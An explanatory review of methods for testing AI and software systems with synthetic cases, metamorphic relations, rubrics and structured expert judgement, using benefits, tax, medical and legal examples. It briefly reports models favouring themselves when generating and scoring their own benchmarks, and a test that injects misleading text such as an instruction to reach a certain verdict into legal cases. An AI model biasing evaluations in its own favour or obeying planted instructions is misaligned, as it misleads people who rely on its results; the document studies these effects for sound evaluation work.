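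They support this with a simplified model in which users encounter one random situation per round. If a system fails in 1,000 situations and developers fix half of the failures they see, fixing everything takes about 15,000 rounds on average, because the last few failures take so long to turn up. If the situations instead form 100 groups of ten, and developers try to fix the whole group whenever one member appears, they finish in about 5,200 rounds even if only one attempt in ten succeeds. The gain depends on choosing groups whose members fail for the same reason.

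### Checking whether the cases are realistic

The most common way to check whether artificial cases are realistic is to ask experts. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a physician and trained annotators gave 324 simulated sessions an average of 4.37 out of 5 for realism. A high rating is hard to interpret without knowing what real cases would get. In *Patient-Zero* (2025), four physicians rated both artificial and real patient records, and the artificial ones scored higher on several measures. Since an artificial record can't be more realistic than a real one, the raters were probably rewarding tidiness.

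*Amalgam* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether records are realistic, and has it score held-out real records as a baseline. The judge compares each record with similar real ones, so it could give a low score to a valid but unprecedented case. A generator that discards low-scoring records would then lose the cases that testers most want.

Another check is whether anyone can tell the artificial cases from the others. Hagiwara and colleagues showed three doctors 20 pairs of triage cases, one artificial and one written by hand, and the doctors could not tell which was which. This is a fairly weak test, because a doctor who could spot the artificial case 65% of the time would typically get 13 of the 20 pairs right, and someone guessing would do at least that well 13% of the time.

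Alsentzer and colleagues trained a classifier to separate their simulated patients from real ones in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whom other doctors could not diagnose. It was right 94.9% of the time, mostly by using symptoms rare in one group and almost absent from the other. But the matched groups contained 2,420 simulated patients and only 121 real ones. If the classifier's test had the same mix, always answering "simulated" would have scored 95.2%. Alsentzer and colleagues regard the differences as quirks of how the network records symptoms, but a classifier can detect such quirks even if they have no effect on diagnosis.

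For testing, it matters more whether scores on artificial cases predict scores on real ones, and the evidence is mixed. Alsentzer and colleagues found that nine ranking methods did about as well on simulated patients as on real ones, except in the easiest category. The gap was larger for Exomiser, which ranked the right gene first for 96% to 97% of simulated patients but for only six of 11 known gene-disease links in real families, although it ranked the right gene in its top seven for all 11. The families came from another programme for hard-to-diagnose patients, so their cases were probably harder than average.

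*EnterpriseRAG* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicting documents, compared 27 natural conflicts with 282 artificial ones. Scores for recognising the conflict differed by 3.8 percentage points, and scores for following instructions by 0.4. The confidence intervals lay within 20 points either way, so the true differences could still be sizeable. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) found that models did far worse on code from real projects than on artificial exercises, mainly because the tasks were of different types.

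Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, compared test questions written by a language model with questions written by people for two reading tests. Reviewers often preferred the model's questions, which followed the instructions more closely, but those questions were easier. On a test of reasoning about quantities, GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human questions and 84.8 on the generated ones. On a test of understanding negation, GPT-4o came last of five models on the human questions and first on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues suggest that the steps they took to make the questions valid may also have made them easier.

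How well results on generated cases match results on human-written ones also depends on which model generates them. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), model rankings on generated questions correlated with rankings on human-written questions at 0.92 when one model wrote the test and at 0.74 when another did. Hagiwara and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92, between scores on their generated cases and scores on the handwritten ones, but they tested only six models, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. The handwritten cases were not real casualties either.

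### Blind spots in the generator

A generator can vary only the features recorded in its source. If a catalogue omits a symptom that appears mainly in older patients, no simulated patient will have it as part of the disease, and a program that uses the same catalogue will not score lower for omitting it. Exomiser's test had this problem, because the simulated patients' symptoms came from the same kind of catalogue entries that Exomiser compares patients with. Alsentzer and colleagues did not model sex, so tests on their simulated patients can't show whether a program performs worse for women.

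Deleting one link from a database, as Bone and colleagues did, only partly recreates the state of knowledge before the link was discovered. Alsentzer and colleagues point out that discovering a gene's role often leads researchers to record other facts about the gene and its symptoms, which stay in the database after the link is deleted. They instead restricted the ranking programs to knowledge from early 2015 and treated anything discovered later as new. This is a fairer test of how programs handle discoveries, but every simulated disease still comes from a 2019 catalogue, so diseases that nobody had described by then are missing.

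Language models have a similar problem when they test themselves or closely related models. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), three leading models each wrote texts in less widely used languages, translated all three models' texts into English and scored the translations. Each model ranked itself first. Part of this advantage remained when an independent program did the scoring, so part of it came from the texts. When a model wrote a text together with its own reference translation, the later translations were better than when it wrote the text alone, which suggests that it tended to write things it could translate.

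In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) traced 67% of this kind of bias in mathematics, and 80% in language understanding, to wrong reference answers. A model that makes a mistake in the answer key is likely to repeat it when taking the test, and the scorer then marks the mistake as correct. They reduced the bias by having several models reword one another's questions and compare answers, and by giving more weight to the less biased generators. The generated tests' average correlation with tests made by people rose from 0.66 to 0.83. These methods can't correct a mistake that all the models make, such as overlooking the same obscure exemption in a benefits rule.

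Developers also train their systems on artificial cases, which can add to the problem. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained a model on 104,666 artificial cases but tested it on real patient records. A test made with the same generator would have measured mainly how well the model had learned the generator's patterns.

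### Finding failures without measuring how common they are

A defender of artificial cases can reply that a test doesn't need to resemble the population to find a fault. If a case is possible and its reference answer is right, a wrong output shows that the system can fail, whatever produced the case.

Alsentzer and colleagues had only 29 real patients with a new disease caused by a gene with no known link to any disease, but 333 simulated ones. For these simulated patients, six of the nine methods ranked the right gene between 10th and 13th on average. With about 14 candidates, a random ordering would average between 7th and 8th, so these methods did worse than chance. This is probably because they match patients with recorded diseases and symptoms, and most of the wrong genes had more on record than the right one. The fault barely affects an overall score, because such patients make up about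 1% of the simulated group.

Each apparent failure still needs checking. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 yes-or-no cases and 160 have wrong reference answers, which is about the rate of faulty statements from LINK. A system that is right 90% of the time will disagree with the reference answer in 84 of the 840 sound cases and 144 of the 160 faulty ones, so about 63% of its apparent failures will be errors in the test. An expert would need to review 228 cases to find the 84 real failures, which is much less work than reviewing all 1,000.

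The generator sets how often each circumstance appears, so the share of artificial cases that a system gets wrong does not measure its failure rate in use. Testers need the real frequency from another source. Suppose the invented system wrongly refuses 40 of 50 artificial claims involving one circumstance, and a national survey finds that it affects 1 in 100,000 people. If the artificial claims resemble real ones, the system will wrongly refuse about eight of the ten such people who apply each year.

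Passing 10,000 artificial cases without a failure does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate among real claimants, because the rule of three assumes that testers drew their cases from that population. It does show that the system handled those particular cases, including any combinations of circumstances that no past claimant had.

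## Testing without knowing the right answer

A tester can easily invent a claimant over 50 who has epilepsy, works nights and looks after a disabled brother, but it is harder to work out which benefits she should get. Software engineers call a source of correct outputs a test *oracle*. The *oracle problem* arises when no oracle exists or when, as *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) notes, obtaining or using one would take too many resources. Past decisions can serve as an oracle for ordinary claims, but not for a combination of circumstances that no past claimant has had. An expert could write the answer for her case, but probably not for thousands of cases like it.

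A *metamorphic test* runs the system on two related cases and checks whether the outputs stand in a required relation, so the tester doesn't need to know either correct output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), partly to learn more from tests that a program had already passed. For example, adding 2π to an angle never changes its sine, so a program that gives clearly different sines for 1.2 and 1.2 + 2π has a fault. For the claimant with epilepsy, the tester could change her telephone number and check that the award stays the same, or add ten hours of care a week and check that it doesn't fall.

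### Tax returns that differ in one entry

*Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenTaxSolver, a free program that calculates US federal income tax. US tax law, with its regulations and rulings, runs to nearly 9,000 pages, so the correct answer for an unusual taxpayer is hard to work out. Mistakes can also cost taxpayers money, because the US Tax Court has ruled that accidental misuse of tax software is no defence against a penalty.

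The researchers worked with tax experts to write 16 relations based on the tax authority's published guidance. For example, a blind taxpayer must owe no more tax than an otherwise identical sighted one. Some relations compare four returns. In one of these, extra children must reduce a couple's tax by at least as much when their income is below $400,000 as when it is above, because the child tax credit starts to shrink at that threshold.

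Another relation concerns the earned income tax credit, which is for workers on low and moderate incomes. In 2020, a married couple filing jointly could not get it if their income was above $56,844. The user enters the amount of the credit, but that entry should have no effect if the couple's income is above the limit. The table shows one such pair, with invented figures.

| | First return | Second return |
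|---|---|---|
| Filing status | Married, filing jointly | Married, filing jointly |
| Income | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Earned income credit claimed | $0 | $2,000 |
| All other entries | Same | Same |
| Refund if the program applies the limit | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Refund if the program ignores the limit | $1,500 | $3,500 |

The tester doesn't need to know whether $1,500 is the right refund, because any difference between the two refunds reveals a fault. On the 2020 version of OpenTaxSolver, all 18,258 tests of this relation failed.

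A tool called TenForty generated the returns. It starts from a few sample returns and changes entries at random to make a base return. It then makes a partner by changing only the entries that the relation allows to differ, runs both returns, and records a failure if they break the relation by more than a small tolerance. It makes further changes to the returns that produce the largest violations. When a base return passes, TenForty tries up to 90 partners for it, because a program that failed with 5% of partners would pass with all 90 only about 1% of the time. In 15 minutes it could usually test about 36,000 pairs or 18,000 groups of four.

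The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every relation that applied to them. The 2020 version failed seven of the 16, and the 2021 version failed six. The most frequent failures came from missing eligibility checks. In 2020, for instance, married people who filed separately could not claim the earned income credit or the education credit, but the program broke each of these relations in at least 80% of tests. Only about 2% of federal returns in 2016 used this filing status, so a random sample would contain few of them.

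Other faults were much rarer. Under one relation, choosing itemised deductions must not reduce a couple's refund if those deductions exceed the standard one. This relation failed in ten of about 36,000 tests, which Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues attribute to rounding when the refund is close to zero. A relation about medical expenses failed 15 times on the 2020 version but 5,508 times, about a fifth of tests, on the 2021 version. They suspect the cause is an option, added in 2020, that lets users choose between standard and itemised deductions.

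The missing checks matter to people who rely on the software to tell them which credits they can claim, presumably a common reason for using it. They would not harm someone who claims only the credits she is entitled to.

One of the faults disappeared without a repair because the law changed. For 2021, Congress let married people who file separately claim the earned income credit, so a program that had never checked their filing status was now correct. A tester still using the 2020 relation would have reported a fault that no longer existed.

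### Four kinds of relation

Relations like these fall into four broad kinds, which differ in how much the tester has to know.

| Requirement | Example from US tax |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant change must not matter | Medical expenses make no difference to someone who takes the standard deduction |
| More of a qualifying factor must not hurt | A blind taxpayer owes no more than a sighted one with the same finances |
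| Similar people must get similar treatment | Two people whose incomes differ by $10 owe nearly the same tax |
| A known change must move the output by a known amount | Raising education expenses from $2,000 to $3,000 adds $250 to a tax credit |

Relations that specify only the direction in which an output should change can miss large errors. In *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025) give the example of a single taxpayer who owes 10% on the first $11,600 of income and 12% on the next band. The tax on $20,000 is $1,160 + $1,008, or $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12% on everything calculates $2,400. It still charges more tax on higher incomes, so it passes a test that checks only for that increase.

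A test that checks how much the tax rises can catch this fault, but only at some incomes. When income rises from $10,000 to $11,000, the tax should rise by $100, but the faulty program adds $120. Between $20,000 and $21,000, the correct increase is also $120, so the program passes. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues have a language model read the tax rules and pick incomes on both sides of each boundary between tax bands. One set is $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000, with the boundary between the 12% and 22% bands at $40,525. Tax should rise by 12 cents per extra dollar between the first and second incomes, and by an average of about 18 cents between the first and third. A flat-rate program gives the same figure for both, so it fails the test.

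Their test checks only that the second rate is higher, not the exact amounts. In another of their examples, a tax credit covers all of the first $2,000 of education expenses and a quarter of the next $2,000. A faulty program cut the tax by $1,200 for each extra $1,000 of expenses, both below and above $2,000. The test flagged the program because the rate didn't drop above $2,000. A test of exact amounts would also have shown that the cut below $2,000 should have been $1,000 for each extra $1,000. But testers who write exact relations for every part of a rule have more or less built the oracle they lacked.

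### Similar people and the choice of distance

Dwork and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), gave a formal version of the idea that similar people should get similar treatment. Let M(x) be the probabilities that the system assigns to the possible outcomes for person x, and let d(x, y) be the distance between persons x and y, on a scale from 0 to 1. The requirement, known as a Lipschitz condition, is that for every pair of people

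D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, D is just the difference between the two chances of approval. If a system approves one claimant with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.7, the gap is 0.2, which is acceptable only if the claimants are at least 0.2 apart. A distance of zero means that the differences between two people are irrelevant and the system must treat them identically. A distance of one allows any difference in treatment.

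Dwork and colleagues wanted a standard for individuals because a system can approve two groups at equal rates and still be blatantly unfair to particular members. Their condition applies to every possible pair of people, so it covers people who appear in no sample. If nobody in the data resembles the claimant with epilepsy, the tester can invent an otherwise identical person who works one night fewer a week and compare the system's decisions on the two.

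The main objection is that someone has to choose the distance. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that this task falls to policymakers, and that two people may be similar for one purpose but not for another. A claimant's address, for instance, might be irrelevant to a disability benefit but decisive for help with rent. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) warns that even writing down a suitable distance may be infeasible when there are many possible people. The 20 yes-or-no questions on the invented system's form allow about 550 billion pairs of different profiles.

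A formula could calculate those distances, for example by counting the answers on which two people differ, but it would give epilepsy the same weight as a trivial detail. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal to use a human arbiter instead. Either way, somebody has to decide which differences count, just as in the reference class problem. The choice matters most for unusual people, because a distance that places them far from everyone else puts no limit on how the system treats them.

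### Irrelevant details in medical and legal questions

Language models read ordinary text, so testers can vary details that a form does not record, such as a patient's tone. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite medical cases in four ways. One version swapped the patient's gender and another removed it, after a filter had excluded cases where gender might matter medically. The other two made the patient sound more colourful or more uncertain. Five models then decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed a test or referral. Ten physicians judged a subset of the cases, with three independently assessing each version.

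On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians did. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, which had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, never lost more than 3.6 points.

A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority advice had stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but the comparison favors them because the cases were selected for having the same majority advice before and after the rewrite. Changes in accuracy also understate how often a model changed its answer, because a new mistake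 on one case can cancel out a corrected one on another.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports a similar effect in 12 open clinical models, which lost about ten points when the same cases were written in a patient's distinctive voice. Larger models did no better. Some of the loss may come from the randomness setting, which was higher when the patients' versions were generated than for the clinical one. The loss was 6.8 points on 84 questions that kept the full clinical description alongside the patient's words.

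*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed details that should not affect the sentence, such as the defendant's sex or whether the court broadcast the trial. It left out cases where a detail could matter legally, such as occupation in a bribery case. This produced 177,100 sets of case facts. With the randomness setting at zero, changing a detail changed the model's output in roughly 15% to 18% of judgments (the paper gives both figures).

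Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the detail. If a system gives one verdict 90% of the time and the opposite verdict 10% of the time, two runs on the same case will disagree 18% of the time. Setting randomness to zero reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models 500 questions based on real disputes at that setting, and found that the same model sometimes named a different winner when asked exactly the same question again. Testers therefore need to run each unaltered case several times to see how often the answer changes.

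Hu and colleagues also checked whether a detail made sentences consistently harsher or consistently more lenient, which random variation would not do. By this measure, 14 of 15 models showed significant bias. For example, where the defendant's sex made a difference, models were generally more lenient towards women. Earlier research had found the same pattern in human decisions.

People who write to a chatbot without a lawyer's help are also likely to include irrelevant facts and typos. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) added typos or sentences about beautiful scenery to 100 law exam questions. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell, and their ranking changed.

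Models can also ignore an irrelevant detail better than people do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. When the precedent supported upholding, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs with the sympathetic defendant and 24 of 25 with the unsympathetic one. The judges upheld it 40% of the time for the sympathetic defendant and every time for the unsympathetic one, though only about eight judges saw each version. Posner and Saran add that a judge might reasonably treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's state of mind during the crime, so the detail may not be entirely irrelevant.

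### Consistent but wrong

A system that gives everyone the same answer will pass any test that checks whether irrelevant details change its answer. A tax program that reported a refund of zero for every taxpayer would pass all 16 relations in the OpenTaxSolver study, because each relation allows equal outputs. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) makes the general point that a lack of violations does not show that software is free of faults.

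Testers who don't know the right answer to a case can still change a fact that should alter the answer, then check whether the answer changes. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese criminal law in *Which Changes Matter?*, for instance by changing an intentional act to a negligent one. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 on a measure of whether its list of applicable statutes changed when it should. When the researchers instead added text designed to mislead, such as an invented legal authority or an instruction to reach a certain verdict, the list stayed the same only about 6% of the time. Because the text was deliberately misleading, the figure is weak evidence of how GPT-5.2 handles ordinary irrelevant details. A system that checked the facts against statutes written as logical rules did better on both tests, scoring 0.84 on the first and keeping its list unchanged in 26% of cases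 on the second.

Tests of similar treatment have the opposite weakness, because they can flag a correct decision. In 2020, a child under 17 was worth up to $2,000 in tax credits, and an older dependant was worth $500. Two families whose children were born a day apart, on either side of the cut-off, could therefore owe taxes that differed by $1,500. A test that requires small differences in age to have small effects would report a fault in a program that applied this rule correctly. To pass the test, the program would have to spread the drop over several ages, which would give families on both sides of the cut-off the wrong credit. A tester who knows the rule can instead require the credit to fall by exactly $1,500 at 17.

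Metamorphic tests can also only vary facts that a program accepts as input. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues describe an earlier study of tax software by Nina Olson, then the US National Taxpayer Advocate, which used four fictitious taxpayers. Some of them qualified for special tax relief for victims of Hurricane Katrina, but several programs included no question about it. If those programs had no way to record that a taxpayer was a Katrina victim, comparing two returns could not have revealed the omission.

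## Using expert judgement

Someone who knew about the tax relief for Hurricane Katrina victims could have noticed that a program had no question about it. People with that kind of knowledge can help a tester by naming cases that might arise, supplying or grading answers, and estimating how likely the system is to fail. Someone good at one of these tasks may be poor at another. A caseworker with 20 years' experience can probably recall dozens of odd claims, but may have no idea whether a new program gets 1% or 10% of them wrong.

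### Naming cases that could arise

Experts asked to list unusual cases tend to list the ones they remember. In a structured hazard review, they instead go through the system piece by piece. The best-known version is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s to find out how a plant could go wrong.

To review the invented system, the agency would gather a team made up of a chair, a note-taker, a developer, a benefits lawyer, a caseworker and someone who has made a claim. The team would divide the process into small parts and write down what the designers intended for each one. For example, the claimant enters the hours of care she gives each week, and the system checks whether they reach 35. The chair would then read out a fixed list of guide words, and for each word the team would look for ways a real claim could depart from the intention.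 The table lists examples for the woman with epilepsy who works nights and looks after her disabled brother.

| Guide word | Possible situation | What the system might do |
|---|---|---|
| No | She can't give a number, because her brother needs someone in the house but seldom needs hands-on help | Treat the blank as zero |
| More | She also looks after her mother, and gives each of them 20 hours | Add the hours when the rules count each person separately |
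| Less | Her brother spends three weeks in hospital | End the award permanently |
| As well as | Her sister claims for the same brother | Pay both or refuse both |
| Part of | He lives with her for half of each month | Average the hours wrongly |
| Reverse | He looks after her when she has a seizure | Ignore it, because the form has no field for it |
| Other than | She helps him by phone during her night shifts | Count hours that the rules exclude |
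| Late | She claims after his death, for earlier months | Refuse because she is no longer a carer |

For each plausible situation, the team records the likely cause, the harm to the claimant and any later check that might catch the mistake. The lawyer works out the right decision, and the situation becomes a synthetic case. Twenty questions and eight guide words give 160 combinations, which take about 20 hours to discuss at seven or eight minutes each.

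A team can also start from bad outputs and work back to the people who might receive them. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, list 13 kinds of error in medical answers, taken from earlier research and revised with clinicians. The errors include wrong doses, advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care, and treatments that are dangerous for the particular patient. A team could take that last error and look for patients whose other illness or medicine is so uncommon that a system might overlook it.

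Two teams working separately can estimate how many hazards they have missed. Suppose one team names 40 hazards, the other names 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, there are about 60. The two teams have named 50, so they have missed about 10. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same things, as people with the same training often do.

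That is a good reason to include people who live with the circumstances. A claimant knows what she had to leave out of a form to complete it, and the caseworker who reads it may not. The claimant would probably also think of the "reverse" situation in the table sooner than a lawyer would. A patient group may have heard from more people with a rare disease than any one doctor has treated. But volunteers are more likely to be people who got through the process than people who gave up on it, and people who know a situation well may not know what the rules require. There seems to be little published evidence on how many extra failures such people find.

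### Panels, adjudication and rubrics

The usual way to get a more reliable reference answer is to ask several experts. In *ER-Reason* (2025), a test based on emergency room notes, two senior physicians independently annotated each step of the diagnosis and a third settled their disagreements, a process called adjudication. If three experts each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, only 2.8% of the adjudicated answers will be wrong. But if all three learned the same mistaken rule, the first two will agree on the wrong answer and the third won't review the case.

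Written medical advice can be good in many ways, so graders often use a *rubric*, a list of things an answer should or should not contain, each with a point value. For example, a rubric might give 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 4 for asking when the symptoms began, and −6 for suggesting a home remedy. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance and suggests a home remedy, but doesn't ask when the symptoms began, gets 3 of the 13 available points, or 23%.

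OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known test of this kind. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some of the conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that leading models' average scores had doubled within a year but that worst-case performance was still about a third lower.

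HealthBench Professional, the successor to HealthBench for clinicians' own questions, came out in April 2026. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports that at least three physicians adjudicated every example. About a third of the cases come from physicians deliberately looking for weaknesses, so these physicians were proposing cases as well as grading them. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the best system scored 59.0, while answers written by physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

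Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since a long answer has more chances to satisfy a criterion than a busy doctor's short one. But OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar result from a comparison without point totals. A separate panel of physicians compared answers from physicians and models across 3,500 reviewed responses, and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant highest. However, OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it used representative conversations, which provide little evidence about unusual patients. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes the newest test in the series, which covers a wide range of mental health conversations. OpenAI developed it with help from more than 80 licensed experts, partly because earlier tests had concentrated on emergencies.

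### Errors that rubrics miss

A rubric is poor at penalising errors that its author did not anticipate. To test this, Farrow and colleagues had one model answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third medical test. Another model, which had not seen the rubric, then inserted a single error into each answer, and the researchers scored both versions. On all three tests, the two versions most often tied. With each tie counted as half a win, the original answer beat the altered one 59.9% of the time on HealthBench, where 50% would mean that the rubric did not distinguish them. In one example, inserting a hundredfold overdose barely changed the score.

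Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 pairs of answers and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the inserted error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They were unanimous about some kinds of error that the rubrics were especially bad at catching, such as wrong doses.

Adding a criterion for a known type of error helped. With one for fabricated evidence, the grader caught 90.6% of fabrications, but it also frequently flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly ones published after its training data ended. Farrow and colleagues also checked each claim against search results. In 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers, some of which may have contained real mistakes. When a patient has an unusual combination of illnesses, the rubric's author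 may never have come across the fact that makes a piece of advice dangerous.

### Giving credit for a spread of opinion

A *script concordance test* uses disagreement among experts in its scoring, whereas adjudication resolves it into a single answer. Each question describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and adds a new fact. The test-taker rates how the fact changes the suggestion's likelihood or merit, usually on a scale from −2 to +2. Answers earn credit according to how many members of an expert panel chose them.

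Suppose a patient has chest pain, the suggested diagnosis is a heart attack, and the new fact is that pressing on the chest makes the pain worse. Of ten panel members, seven choose −1, two choose −2 and one chooses 0. The most popular answer, −1, earns a full point, while −2 earns 2/7 of a point and 0 earns 1/7.

*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* introduced a benchmark of these questions for language models, and McCoy and colleagues published it in a journal in 2025. The benchmark has 750 questions from ten datasets, according to PCMedProject's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* The models often scored below senior trainee doctors, which AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes to overconfidence. Of two OpenAI models that are now long out of date, the early reasoning model o1-preview did worse than the simpler GPT-4o, although o1-preview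 usually did better on other medical tests.

This scoring method measures agreement with the panel, which may be wrong. If five members choose −1 and five choose +1, both answers earn full credit, even though one group must be mistaken about the direction. *ER-Reason* also uses questions in this style, but it scores them against the adjudicated answer, so an answer that only one of the first two physicians chose may get no credit. For rare conditions, the spread of the panel's answers is useful in itself, because a wide spread shows that the reference answer is weak.

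### Estimating how likely a failure is

If no test case exists, a tester may have to ask experts how often the system would fail. The statistician Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the tester can check. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal seed question as one whose answer is not yet known but will be later.

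For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that she is 90% sure contains the true value. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 5% of true values will fall below her range, 45% between its lower end and the median, 45% between the median and the upper end, and 5% above it. Let p(i) be these four expected shares, s(i) the shares that actually occur, and N the number of seed questions. The model calculates

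X = 2N × sum of s(i) × ln[s(i) / p(i)]

which grows as the two sets of shares move apart. The *calibration* score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an X at least this large, calculated from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. As *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains, it is a p-value. The *informativeness* score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a broad background range. Multiplying the two scores and rescaling the products to add up to 100% gives the weights. According to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

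In this invented example, three experts each answer ten seed questions. The second column counts the true values that fell in each of the four regions, from below the expert's 90% range to above it. The third column gives the typical width of those ranges as a share of the background range.

| Expert | True values in each region | Width of 90% range | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
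|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 38% | 0.83 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 56% |
| Ben | 0, 4, 4, 2 | 17% | 0.30 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 44% |
| Cara | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4% | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0% |

Six of the ten true values fell outside Cara's ranges, and a cut-off of 0.05 excludes her, even though she sounds the most precise. The tester now asks how often the invented system would wrongly refuse claims from carers with epilepsy who work nights. From the experts' ranges, the tester calculates that Ana gives a 30% chance that the rate exceeds 1 in 100, Ben gives 10% and Cara gives 1%. The weighted average is 21%, compared with 14% if all three count equally.

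But ten seed questions are very few. Ana and Ben each had two true values outside their ranges, but both of Ben's fell on the same side. If one had fallen on the other side, his calibration would have matched Ana's and his weight would have risen from 44% to 68%.

The agency could make seed questions by withholding the system's test results for 20 common circumstances and asking the experts to predict them. This would show who can predict the system's failures on common claims, but not whether the same people can predict failures in circumstances that no test case contains.

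### SHELF, IDEA and the evidence on weighting

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, relies on discussion instead of seed questions. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes the process. Experts first get a short lesson in probability. They may then express their views by placing chips in the columns of a chart, with more chips where they think the true value is more likely to be. A facilitator then leads a discussion, which usually ends with the group agreeing on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing it.

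*Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) expands IDEA as investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts make individual estimates, discuss them, and then make new individual estimates. They do not have to agree. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically, weighting them either equally or by performance.

The procedures treat persistent disagreement differently. In *Pain score distribution*, a SHELF study of elbow surgery, the experts' estimates were too far apart for the researchers to combine mathematically, so the experts met and agreed on one distribution. That distribution alone does not show how far apart their estimates had been. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* similarly criticises committees for trying to remove uncertainty by forcing agreement.

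Supporters of performance weights cite a study by Eggstaff and colleagues of 62 earlier expert panels. It split each panel's seed questions in every possible way, calculated weights from one part and scored the combined estimates on the other. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* presents the results as clear support for performance weights over equal ones. Scoring on separate questions answers one objection in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), that earlier comparisons scored the weights on the same questions that had produced them. The other objection still applies, because the study used the classical model's own measure, calibration multiplied by informativeness. Performance weights therefore seem better at what they are designed to do, but their advantage may be smaller on a different measure or on questions unlike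 the seeds.

### When experts disagree

All three jobs depend on experts knowing the answer, or at least recognising a good one. Yet the two scorers for the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases agreed on only 66% of scores, even though they had the confirmed diagnoses and were judging only how close a model's answer came. Reese and colleagues note that judging closeness also takes specialised knowledge of the disease.

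Agreement is higher when the rule is narrow. In RareArena, a set of published rare disease cases, GPT-4o decided whether each suggested disease matched the recorded one, belonged to a broader category containing it, or was unrelated. Chen and colleagues, who used the set to test their rare disease model, report agreement as kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the first suggestion, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.95 with one clinician and 0.97 with another. For the top five suggestions, it was 0.83 and 0.87, and the clinicians' kappa with each other was 0.89. Although agreement was high, the rule was too generous, and Chen and colleagues tightened it so that a category as broad as "metabolic disease with cataract" no longer earned partial credit.

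Experts agree much less on broader judgements. In *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for supporting real-world information needs in healthcare* (2023), twelve physicians decided whether a model's answer resembled an expert report and would lead them to the same action. Their kappa was only 0.138.

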